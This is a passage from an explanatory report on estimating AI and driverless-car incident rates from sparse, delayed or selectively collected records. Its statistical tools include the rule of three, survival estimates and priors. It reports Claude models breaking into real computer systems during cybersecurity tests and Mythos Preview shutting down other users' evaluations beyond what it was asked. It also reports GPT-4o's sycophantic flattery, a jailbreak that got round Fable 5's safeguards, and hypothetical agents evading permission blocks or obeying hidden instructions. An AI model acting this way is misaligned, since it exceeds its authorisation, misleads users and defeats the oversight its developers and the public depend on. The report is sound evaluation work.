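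The larger problem is deciding what counts as one incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched both databases for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. A chain ladder applied to the raw entries would mostly have predicted news coverage.

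Their matches in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 for 2024 to 12 for 2025. In any search made in 2026, incidents from 2024 have had an extra year to reach the database, so reporting delays would make these counts understate the true rise. But chatbots also received much more use and press attention in 2025, and correcting for delay does not remove either effect.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated harm and exposure separately. Using figures published by OpenAI, they estimated that US users had 4 million conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. About 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 conversations got bad responses. The number of bad responses therefore rose by two thirds, while their share of conversations fell from 60% to about 33%. These figures are rough and assume that other companies' chatbots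 behave like ChatGPT. Allowing for uncertainty, their model gave a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that risk was escalating. The remaining probability was assigned to an "unclassifiable" category.

They argue that comparing two periods is safer than trusting either count, because a constant bias cancels out. The comparison fails if the bias changes, for example because a wave of lawsuits changes what journalists cover, just as the chain ladder fails if reporting delays change.

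### Anthropic's four incidents

Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

| | Happened | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three incidents | April 2026 or later | 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth incident | January 2026 | August | 9 September |

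An early version of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done something similar in January, but this earliest incident was the last to appear in the record. An evaluator who closed the record on 31 July would have found no incidents before April and might have concluded that the problem began with the models tested that spring.

According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic published its account of the first three incidents six days after finding them. Most of the delay came before discovery, which took up to nearly four months for those three and about seven months for the fourth. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

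The discoveries came from two searches, not a steady flow of reports, so a chain ladder would not help here. It is more useful to ask how much Anthropic searched and how reliably the search could find an incident. The first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed a set of transcripts including the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan to select 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

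Finding all four again is encouraging but not conclusive. If the search had a 70% chance of catching each incident, it would have caught all four 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The people who designed it also knew what the four looked like. A search of Anthropic's transcripts might not cover tests that other organisations run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August after its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

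Anthropic also changed how it classified the incidents. In July, it described the first three as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. In September, after a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A count of alignment failures based on the July account would have included none of the three.

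### Legal deadlines in the EU and California

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models now have some legal duties to report incidents. The main deadlines are:

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |
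| EU code of practice for those models, for companies that sign it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days in general; 10 for deaths; 2 for widespread violations or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The EU is phasing in its rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, so the deadlines in the last row bind a company only once those rules apply to its product.

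As with US car crashes, the time limits generally start when the company learns of the incident or of its model's involvement. If a 15-day rule had applied to Anthropic's January incident, the company could have reported it in late August or September and still met the deadline. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the record is complete 15 days after an incident.

The laws also leave out many incidents. California's law covers only developers of the most advanced models, and it counts loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a single suicide after conversations with a chatbot would not normally qualify. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's definition of a serious incident also excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

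Even the incidents that companies do report may not become public. EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California does not require companies to make their reports public, and neither will a similar New York law that takes effect in 2027. Outside researchers will therefore still depend mostly on news reports, lawsuits and whatever companies choose to disclose.

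## Allowing for selective release and withdrawal of AI systems

An AI system's early safety record could be a poor guide to later risk even if every incident were reported immediately. Companies often release a new system first to people they trust, watch it closely, change it every few weeks and switch it off where it goes wrong. The early record covers only those users, conditions and versions, so any estimate of the risk with later users has to allow for the differences.

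### Selected users and close supervision

Suppose a vendor tries out an agent with 180 specialist security teams and 20 ordinary businesses. The monthly chance of an incident is 1% for a specialist team and 5% for an ordinary business, so the pilot average is 1.4%. After the launch, nine in ten customers are ordinary businesses, so the average more than triples to 4.6% even though the agent is the same.

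An evaluator could have predicted the 4.6% from the pilot by calculating a rate for each group and weighting it by that group's share of the intended customers. This works only if the pilot includes every important group. If all 200 testers had been specialists, the evaluator would have had no rate for ordinary businesses to weight.

Supervision can hide risk in the same way. Suppose the agent attempts ten harmful actions in every 10,000 tasks. During the pilot, staff check its work carefully and stop nine of them, so one does damage. After the launch, busier users stop only half, so five do damage. Even if the vendor improves the agent so that it attempts only five, stopping half of those would still leave more damage than in the pilot. The evaluator should therefore ask how many attempts people stopped, because that count is a better guide than the damage alone to what will happen when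 fewer people are watching.

A better model can make this problem worse, because people trust it more. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best aligned it had released but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Anthropic's staff had often given the model more access than they gave earlier models and checked on it less.

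### Risks that change with time

Attackers get better at defeating a model's safeguards as they share what they know. Suppose their chance of finding a general way around the safeguards is 1% in the first month and rises by one percentage point each month. Their chance of finding one within a year is then 56%, but an evaluator who assumed the monthly chance would stay at 1% would estimate 11%. Incidents could also jump suddenly, since thousands of people can use a published method at once.

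Ordinary users learn too, which can lower the risk, for example when staff discover which tasks an agent does badly. But users also find new things to do with a system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) notes that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. Safety data from that earlier period would contain relatively few such conversations.

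Some harms appear only after long use. Suppose 100 people start using a companion chatbot in January and the number of new users doubles each month. By the end of June the chatbot has 6,300 users, but only the first 100 have used it for six months. If it harms 5% of people in their sixth month of use, the record contains five cases. Dividing those cases by the total exposure of 12,000 person-months gives a yearly risk of about 0.5%, a tenth of the rate that the January users have already experienced. The evaluator has to group people by how long they have used the product, which shows five cases among the 100 people who reached the sixth month.

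Updates make slow harms even harder to study. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. If an evaluator starts a new count with each version, no version runs long enough to show a harm that takes six months to appear. A single count for all versions mixes different products. It is better to count quick harms by version and slow harms by each person's total time of use across versions.

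Versions of an AI system can differ a great deal in how often they act harmfully. After its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a simulation of the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had done so. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. If half the runs came from Mythos 5 and half from a newer model, the average would be 55%, which is far from either model's rate. The test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the percentages to the real world. It says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in ordinary use is an open research problem.

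### When the riskiest deployments disappear

Suppose 1,000 companies each install an agent. Half of these deployments have a 2% chance of an incident each month and the other half have a 10% chance, so the average is 6%. At the end of each month, customers withdraw the agent from 30% of the remaining riskier deployments because it behaves erratically. For simplicity, assume an incident alone never leads a customer to withdraw the agent.

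| Time | Safer deployments | Riskier deployments | Average monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 | 6.0% |
| After 3 months | 500 | 172 | 4.0% |
| After 6 months | 500 | 59 | 2.8% |
| After 12 months | 500 | 7 | 2.1% |

After six months the vendor can truthfully say that the average risk has fallen by more than half, even though no deployment has become safer. The 2.8% figure is right for the deployments still running but too low for the next 1,000 customers. If they are the same mix as the first, they will have about 60 incidents in their first month, not 28.

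A Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts only the first incident in each deployment, has a similar error if the evaluator treats withdrawn deployments as ordinary censored cases. In this example, it gives a 23% chance of an incident within six months and 32% within a year. If all 1,000 deployments had kept running, the figures would have been 29% and 47%. The estimate is too low because the deployments that remained were mostly the safer ones, which makes the censoring informative.

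### Using warning signs

The evaluator can correct for withdrawal if the vendor recorded signs of trouble beforehand. Suppose the vendor logs every deployment in which the agent tries to get round a permission block during its first week, and all of the riskier deployments do this and none of the safer ones do. After three months, 172 of the 500 riskier deployments remain. If the evaluator counts each of them as 2.9 deployments (500/172), using the weighting method described earlier for forecasts, the average risk returns to 6%.

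Real warning signs are less reliable. If 80% of the riskier deployments and 20% of the safer ones had a warning, the same method would give 4.6%, less than a third of the way from the uncorrected 4.0% to the true 6%. The method fully corrects the figure only if, among deployments with the same recorded signs, the withdrawn ones were no riskier than the rest. It also needs some deployments with warnings to stay in use, because it can only weight those that remain.

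The vendor has to log these signs for every deployment from the start. Asking customers why they left is a poor substitute, because some won't answer and others will remember only the last thing that went wrong.

### Counting withdrawal as an outcome

The evaluator can also report withdrawals alongside incidents. After six months, the 1,000 deployments fall into three groups:

- 184 have had an incident
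- 342 left before having one
- 474 are still running without one

These figures need no assumption about what would have happened to the 342. A buyer can see from them that more than half of the deployments ended in an incident or a withdrawal, which the 23% from the survival estimate does not show. The record should also give the reason for each withdrawal, since a customer leaving because of the price is little evidence about safety.

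### A tipping-point analysis

Evaluators often have to give a verdict without knowing what the withdrawn deployments would have done. A tipping-point analysis finds how bad the unseen cases would have to be to change that verdict.

Suppose a buyer will accept the agent if no more than 25% of deployments would have an incident within six months. The agent passes on the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 23%. But 184 deployments have already had an incident, so the agent fails if at least 67 (20%) of the 342 withdrawn deployments would have had one in the rest of the six months. The Kaplan–Meier estimate implies that about 43 (13%) would have.

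The verdict therefore changes if the number is about 50% higher than the survival estimate assumes. It could easily be that high, since customers withdrew these deployments for erratic behaviour, so the evaluator shouldn't pass the agent on this evidence. In the example, the true number is about 108.

With a limit of 40%, the agent would fail only if at least 217 of the 342 unseen cases (63%) would have had an incident. That is five times what the survival estimate implies, so the agent's pass would be much more secure. The calculation doesn't show how likely this is. The evaluator has to judge that from the warning logs and customers' reasons for leaving, or the vendor could run copies of the withdrawn deployments in an isolated environment and observe them. The buyer should set the limit before anyone does the calculation.

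### Cruise's driverless taxis

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, won permission in June 2022 to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. At first it could do so only on certain streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 California regulators allowed paid rides across the city at any hour.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company stopped its driverless service nationwide.

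Paid rides late at night could not show how the cars would handle daytime traffic. That gap may not have mattered in this crash, which happened at about 9:30 p.m. The rarity of the situation probably mattered more. When Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision, it estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a human driver, so the earlier record would probably have contained no such crash even if complete.

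The withdrawal also affects any later industry-wide average. Suppose two companies drive the same distance, one with six crashes per million miles and the other with two. The average is four, but it falls to two when the first company leaves, even though the second company's cars are no safer than before. An evaluator who wants to know whether driverless cars improved after 2023 should compare the same companies before and after. That comparison is impossible for Cruise because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, before the service had resumed driverless rides for the public, so nobody knows how the repaired software would have performed.

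### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

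OpenAI's usual automated evaluations had looked good before release, and the small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test against the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch.

A larger A/B test would probably have made this mistake look better supported, because the test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also added user ratings as a reward in training, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. A longer test might have helped, but only with a different measure, because someone who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot's praise for a rash decision may regret the decision a month later.

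The full release was also too short to show long-term effects. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a huge number may have used the update, but none for more than a few days. An incident list sorted by version could therefore show few harms for a version that OpenAI judged unfit. Listing the rollback as an outcome would keep readers from mistaking the low count for evidence that the version was safe.

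OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and saying that behaviour problems could now block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early. Volunteers may notice faults that automated tests miss, but people who sign up to test software are unlikely to resemble people who turn to a chatbot in distress. The results would need to be weighted towards the users most at risk, which would be possible only if enough of them had volunteered.

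### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's releases in 2026 changed the model, the users and the safeguards within a few months:

| Period | System | Users | What its record could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 24 February | Early versions of Mythos Preview | Anthropic staff and some outside testers | How the public or criminals would use it |
| From April | Mythos Preview | About 50 selected organisations | What attackers would do with access |
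| 9–12 June | Fable 5 | General public | Anything that takes more than three days |
| From 1 July | Fable 5 with a new safeguard | General public | How Fable would answer the requests its safeguards divert |

Anthropic tested the first version of Mythos Preview with a small group for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. The test found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only after more staff started using the model. Anthropic eventually counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations belonging to every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

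Anthropic's explanation shows why a cautious release can produce a weak record. Limiting access to a few people limited the variety of tasks. Rare behaviour appears only after many conversations, and the automated tester could not easily imitate very long ones. The 24-hour limit also led people to look for the most blatant failures.

Nearly all the significant incidents involved earlier versions, and Anthropic believes that changes in training greatly improved the final one. Separating the versions is right, but staff had been using the model for only six weeks when Anthropic published these results, and the final version for only part of that time. A small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious alignment incidents, but we would need to know how much the partners used the model, and for what, before taking much comfort from that.

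In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. A good safety record among them is weak evidence about misuse by criminals. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the model, left out risks from external use because the model was not on general release. It also gave less weight than before to the good record of earlier models, because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on its predecessor than they had been on theirs.

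On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations and said that a general release would need strong safeguards that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no AI developer had yet built. A week later, the company released Fable 5 to everyone and called its new safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had restricted the earlier model less than three months before. The selected organisations' record could not show whether the new safeguards would work, because those organisations had not been trying to break them.

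A universal jailbreak is a method that gets round an AI system's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding faults, without finding one. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic concedes that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The testing is good evidence of how the safeguards would hold up in the first weeks of attack, but weaker evidence of what determined criminals could do in a year.

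Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor, since several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Before restoring access on 1 July, the company added a safeguard that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often.

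At the time of the suspension, Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. Counting the suspension as proof of danger would therefore be unfair, but ignoring it would combine the records of two versions with different safeguards. An evaluator should list the suspension with its cause and start a new count on 1 July. An evaluator who measures exposure in calendar time must also subtract the nearly three weeks when the public could not use the model.

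An incident rate for Fable fairly describes the product as people use it, but it doesn't measure how Fable would handle the requests its safeguards divert. When the safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but those sessions probably include many of the most dangerous requests. Anthropic wants to divert fewer harmless requests, so Fable will answer some kinds of question that are missing from its early record. By Fable 5.1, Anthropic had already reduced the number of false alarms since Fable 5's launch.

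Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was illicit distillation, which means training another model on the original model's answers. This is encouraging, but the public could use Fable for only about a quarter of that period, while older Claude models were available throughout. The cases were also the most notable ones, not a representative sample. A fair comparison would require data on each model's usage, every misuse case Anthropic found, and the date each operation began.

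## What few or no incidents can show

After correcting for late reports, selected users and withdrawn systems, an evaluator may have only two serious incidents, or none, but even a count that small rules out some incident rates.

### The rule of three

If incidents happen independently at a rate of λ per unit of exposure, the chance of seeing none in N units is e^(−λN). This comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. The evaluator looks for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

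e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λN = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and λ is about 3/N

The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on an incident rate at about three divided by the number of hours worked without an incident. If an AI agent has worked for 30,000 hours without a serious incident, the limit is 3/30,000, or one incident per 10,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the record can't show that. A company that wants to show a rate below one per million hours needs three million hours without an incident for 95% confidence, or 4.6 million for 99%.

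A clean record is fragile. If one late report turns up, the limit rises from 3.0/N to 4.7/N.

### One or two incidents

When two incidents have been observed, the exact 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.24 to 7.2, a 30-fold range. The chance of two or more incidents would be 2.5% if the expected number were 0.24, as would the chance of two or fewer if it were 7.2.

| Incidents seen | 95% interval for the expected number | Top divided by bottom |
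|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis with those of human drivers from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, Texas, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate of 3.5 crashes per million miles, but Waymo's figure was based on two crashes in about 560,000 miles. The interval around it runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate.

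### The RAND calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. Crashes were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had no higher death rate, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three again (3.0 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

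That figure is a minimum, since a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting through those miles without a death. Even a fleet twice as safe would have only a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%, a company would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, enough to expect about 96 deaths. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release.

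Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and at its recent pace it would have passed 275 million within about a week. But it drove most of those miles after its release as a commercial service, and at least one person died. With two fatal crashes, the same test would need about 580 million miles.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo counts its own crashes from federally required reports, regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

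Both rates being compared count vehicles in crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The per-driver rate is the right one to compare with a single company's fleet.

The table shows approximate counts calculated from Waymo's published percentages. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, so the last row uses the human rate from Teoh and colleagues, about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

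| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 79–85% lower |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 77–85% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 85–99% lower |
| Death | 2 | 6 | 96% lower to 21% higher |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's counts, but not for errors in the human figures. If the human figures are right, the data show that Waymo has lower rates of injuries, air bag deployments and serious injuries than human drivers, at least on the streets where Waymo has driven. For serious injuries, chance could explain the gap only if the human figure were more than six times too high.

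The data do not show whether Waymo's rate of fatal crashes is lower than that of human drivers. The count of two fatal crashes comes from City Journal, which described Waymo's record at 220 million miles. The total of three serious crashes had not grown by June, so two is probably still right. A fleet with the human death rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time. The human rate in that row is also probably too high for a fair comparison, because it includes faster roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes.

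Waymo also reports 100% fewer serious crashes in each of three cities, but the three zeros are worth very different amounts:

| City | Miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

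Zero incidents in Los Angeles is strong evidence of a rate below that of human drivers. In Austin, the same result barely rules out the human rate, and in Atlanta, human drivers would also have had zero incidents about 15% of the time.

### Criticisms and replies

The safety record of robotaxis is less disputed than two headlines suggest. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes several sceptical researchers, while The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* relies on data about serious injuries. Much of the disagreement is about which level of crash severity should count.

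One of Zipper's sources, Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided 127 million miles by two deaths and found that Waymo did worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. But with only two deaths, the interval for Waymo's death rate ran from about 0.15 to 4.5 times that average. By June 2026 the same calculation gave one death per 136 million miles, better than average, because the cars had driven further without another death. Raifman and Waymo's safety research director, Trent Victor, both agreed that there were too few miles for a clear conclusion. The engineer Phil Koopman estimated that a clear comparison would take about two billion miles.

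Henry Liu, who leads a vehicle-testing centre at the University of Michigan, objected that Waymo controls what it publishes. Waymo replied that its crash and location data are public. Teoh and colleagues have since done an outside check, although they still had to use Waymo's mileage figures. They read the crash reports and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. They found no fatal crashes, but at the human rate there would have been only 1.1 over that distance, so this is very weak evidence that Waymo has a lower fatal crash rate.

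The choice of human benchmark matters more than is clear from the headline figures. Waymo puts the injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 6.7 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.3. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and concentrates on the busy districts it serves, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. If Waymo's figure for serious crashes in San Francisco were also five times too high, the expected total across all cities would fall from 58 to about 32, still far above the observed three.

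Empty cars also complicate injury counts, since nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the crashed Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' study had no occupants. Waymo answers that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that air bag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how badly passengers would be hurt.

The researcher Missy Cummings argues that a safety claim should describe the help cars get from remote staff. Waymo points to an outside audit that found its remote assistance followed industry standards. The crash rate is valid either way, but it measures how safe the cars and staff are together, and it could change if each staff member had to help more cars.

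Koopman also thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates. Waymo says it tests every major update, and that splitting the record would leave too little data in each part. For serious crashes, a count that started in April 2026 would already be useful. Over the next three months, Waymo drove about 51 million miles, a distance in which human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes. Its total of serious crashes did not rise, though some police reports may still have been missing. A count that restarted every week would be useless for serious crashes, because human drivers would have fewer than one in a week's worth of Waymo's miles.

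IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Waymo's results can't substitute for theirs.

### Three crashes against sixteen

In July 2026 a report on New York City claimed that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. According to Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, the claim was based on three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles nationwide and 16 crashes in 1.75 billion miles for the New York fleet. If both had the same underlying rate, there would be about a 36% chance of Waymo having at least three of the 19 crashes.

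The report's 95% intervals overlapped, with 0.003 to 0.040 per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the New York fleet. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that one of Waymo's three crashes involved an empty car waiting at a red light. A Tesla going 98 miles per hour hit another car in the queue, and that car bumped the Waymo.

The main fault, which a wider interval would not have fixed, was that serious injury was defined much more narrowly for New York's professional drivers than for all the city's vehicles. City Journal noticed that the professionals supposedly had 16 crashes with deaths or serious injuries, 15 of them fatal, while for all vehicles serious injuries outnumbered deaths by about 13 to 1. The researchers later retracted the safety comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous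 Vehicles Impact NYC?*, the current version of the report, calls Waymo's record encouraging but says that more miles in more conditions are needed.

### Minor incidents and near misses

Because severe incidents are rare, people may try to estimate their frequency from minor ones. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested judging driverless cars by crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and air bags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal. He read Kalra and Paddock's graph as showing that about a million miles would then be enough.

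Minor incidents can be used to compare two systems' risk of severe ones if the same share turns severe in both. Waymo's figures show that this share can change. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would imply about ten serious ones, but it had three. Its mix of crashes is different too: injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that if the rate of one type of crash falls by more than the total, that type must make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes.

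The estimate from minor crashes was too pessimistic here, but such an estimate could just as easily be too optimistic. Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers wear seat belts less often, which would make each crash more dangerous.

An AI agent could halve its rate of minor incidents and still become more dangerous. Suppose the old version has 1,000 minor incidents and 5 severe ones per million tasks. The new version has 200 minor incidents and 2 severe ones in 400,000 tasks.

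| | Expected from the old version | Seen | New rate as a multiple of the old (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 400 | 200 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Severe | 2 | 2 | 0.12 to 3.6 |

The company can truthfully say that it has halved minor incidents, but its severe rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the old rate to almost four times that rate. Perhaps the update halved ordinary slips, including the few that turn severe, but also made the agent obey malicious instructions hidden in documents. If that new failure caused 10 severe incidents per million tasks and no minor ones, the severe rate would be 12.5 per million, two and a half times the old rate. The company would still have about a 12% chance of seeing two or fewer severe incidents in 400,000 tasks.

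Near misses are more useful when they lead to the severe harm by a known route. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. It reported no collisions, so a record of injuries would have missed the problem entirely. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that regulators are now examining whether the recall worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the new software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...*

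These near misses are good evidence about whether the cars stop for buses, but they can't show how often the cars will hit children, which also depends on how often a child is crossing and whether the car would brake. Even if there had been 60 such incidents without a collision, the rate of collisions per incident could still be as high as 5%, by the rule of three.

Minor incidents can also give an early warning. Waymo has recently driven about four million miles a week. At that pace, it should have two or three injury crashes a week, while human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the injury count would probably show it within a week or two, long before the death count could.

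### Adding prior beliefs

The rule of three uses only the number of incidents and the amount of exposure, but an evaluator may also have laboratory test results or experience with similar systems. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, criticizes Kalra and Paddock for leaving out such evidence. It argues that nobody would build a car without precautions that justify some confidence in its safety in advance, but that confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on this initial confidence.

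A gamma distribution is a convenient way to express such a belief about a rate. It has two parameters, a and b, which work like a imaginary incidents in b units of exposure. After x real incidents in N units, the evaluator adds the two records together:

new estimate of the rate = (a + x) / (b + N)

Suppose an optimist and a sceptic evaluate the same AI agent, measuring exposure in millions of tasks. The optimist starts with a = 1 and b = 10, which gives an average of 0.1 severe incidents per million tasks. The sceptic starts with a = 1 and b = 0.5, which gives an average of 2.

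| Evidence | Optimist's estimate per million tasks | Sceptic's estimate per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| No incidents in 1 million tasks | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Two incidents in 1 million tasks | 0.27 | 2.0 |
| No incidents in 20 million tasks | 0.03 | 0.05 |

After a million tasks without an incident, the evaluators' estimates still differ by a factor of seven, mainly because their initial estimates were so different. After 20 million, they nearly agree. When a is 1 and there are no incidents, the 95% upper limit is 3/(b + N), where N is the number of tasks in millions. After a million tasks, that limit is 0.27 incidents per million tasks for the optimist and 2.0 for the sceptic. The rule of three, which leaves out b, gives 3.0.

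A strong prior can also make bad news look less serious. Two incidents in the first million tasks raise the optimist's estimate only to 0.27, although the optimist would have given such a result less than a 1% chance. The optimist should question the prior instead of just updating it. An evaluator should publish results under at least two priors and say what evidence supports each.

### "No catastrophe so far"

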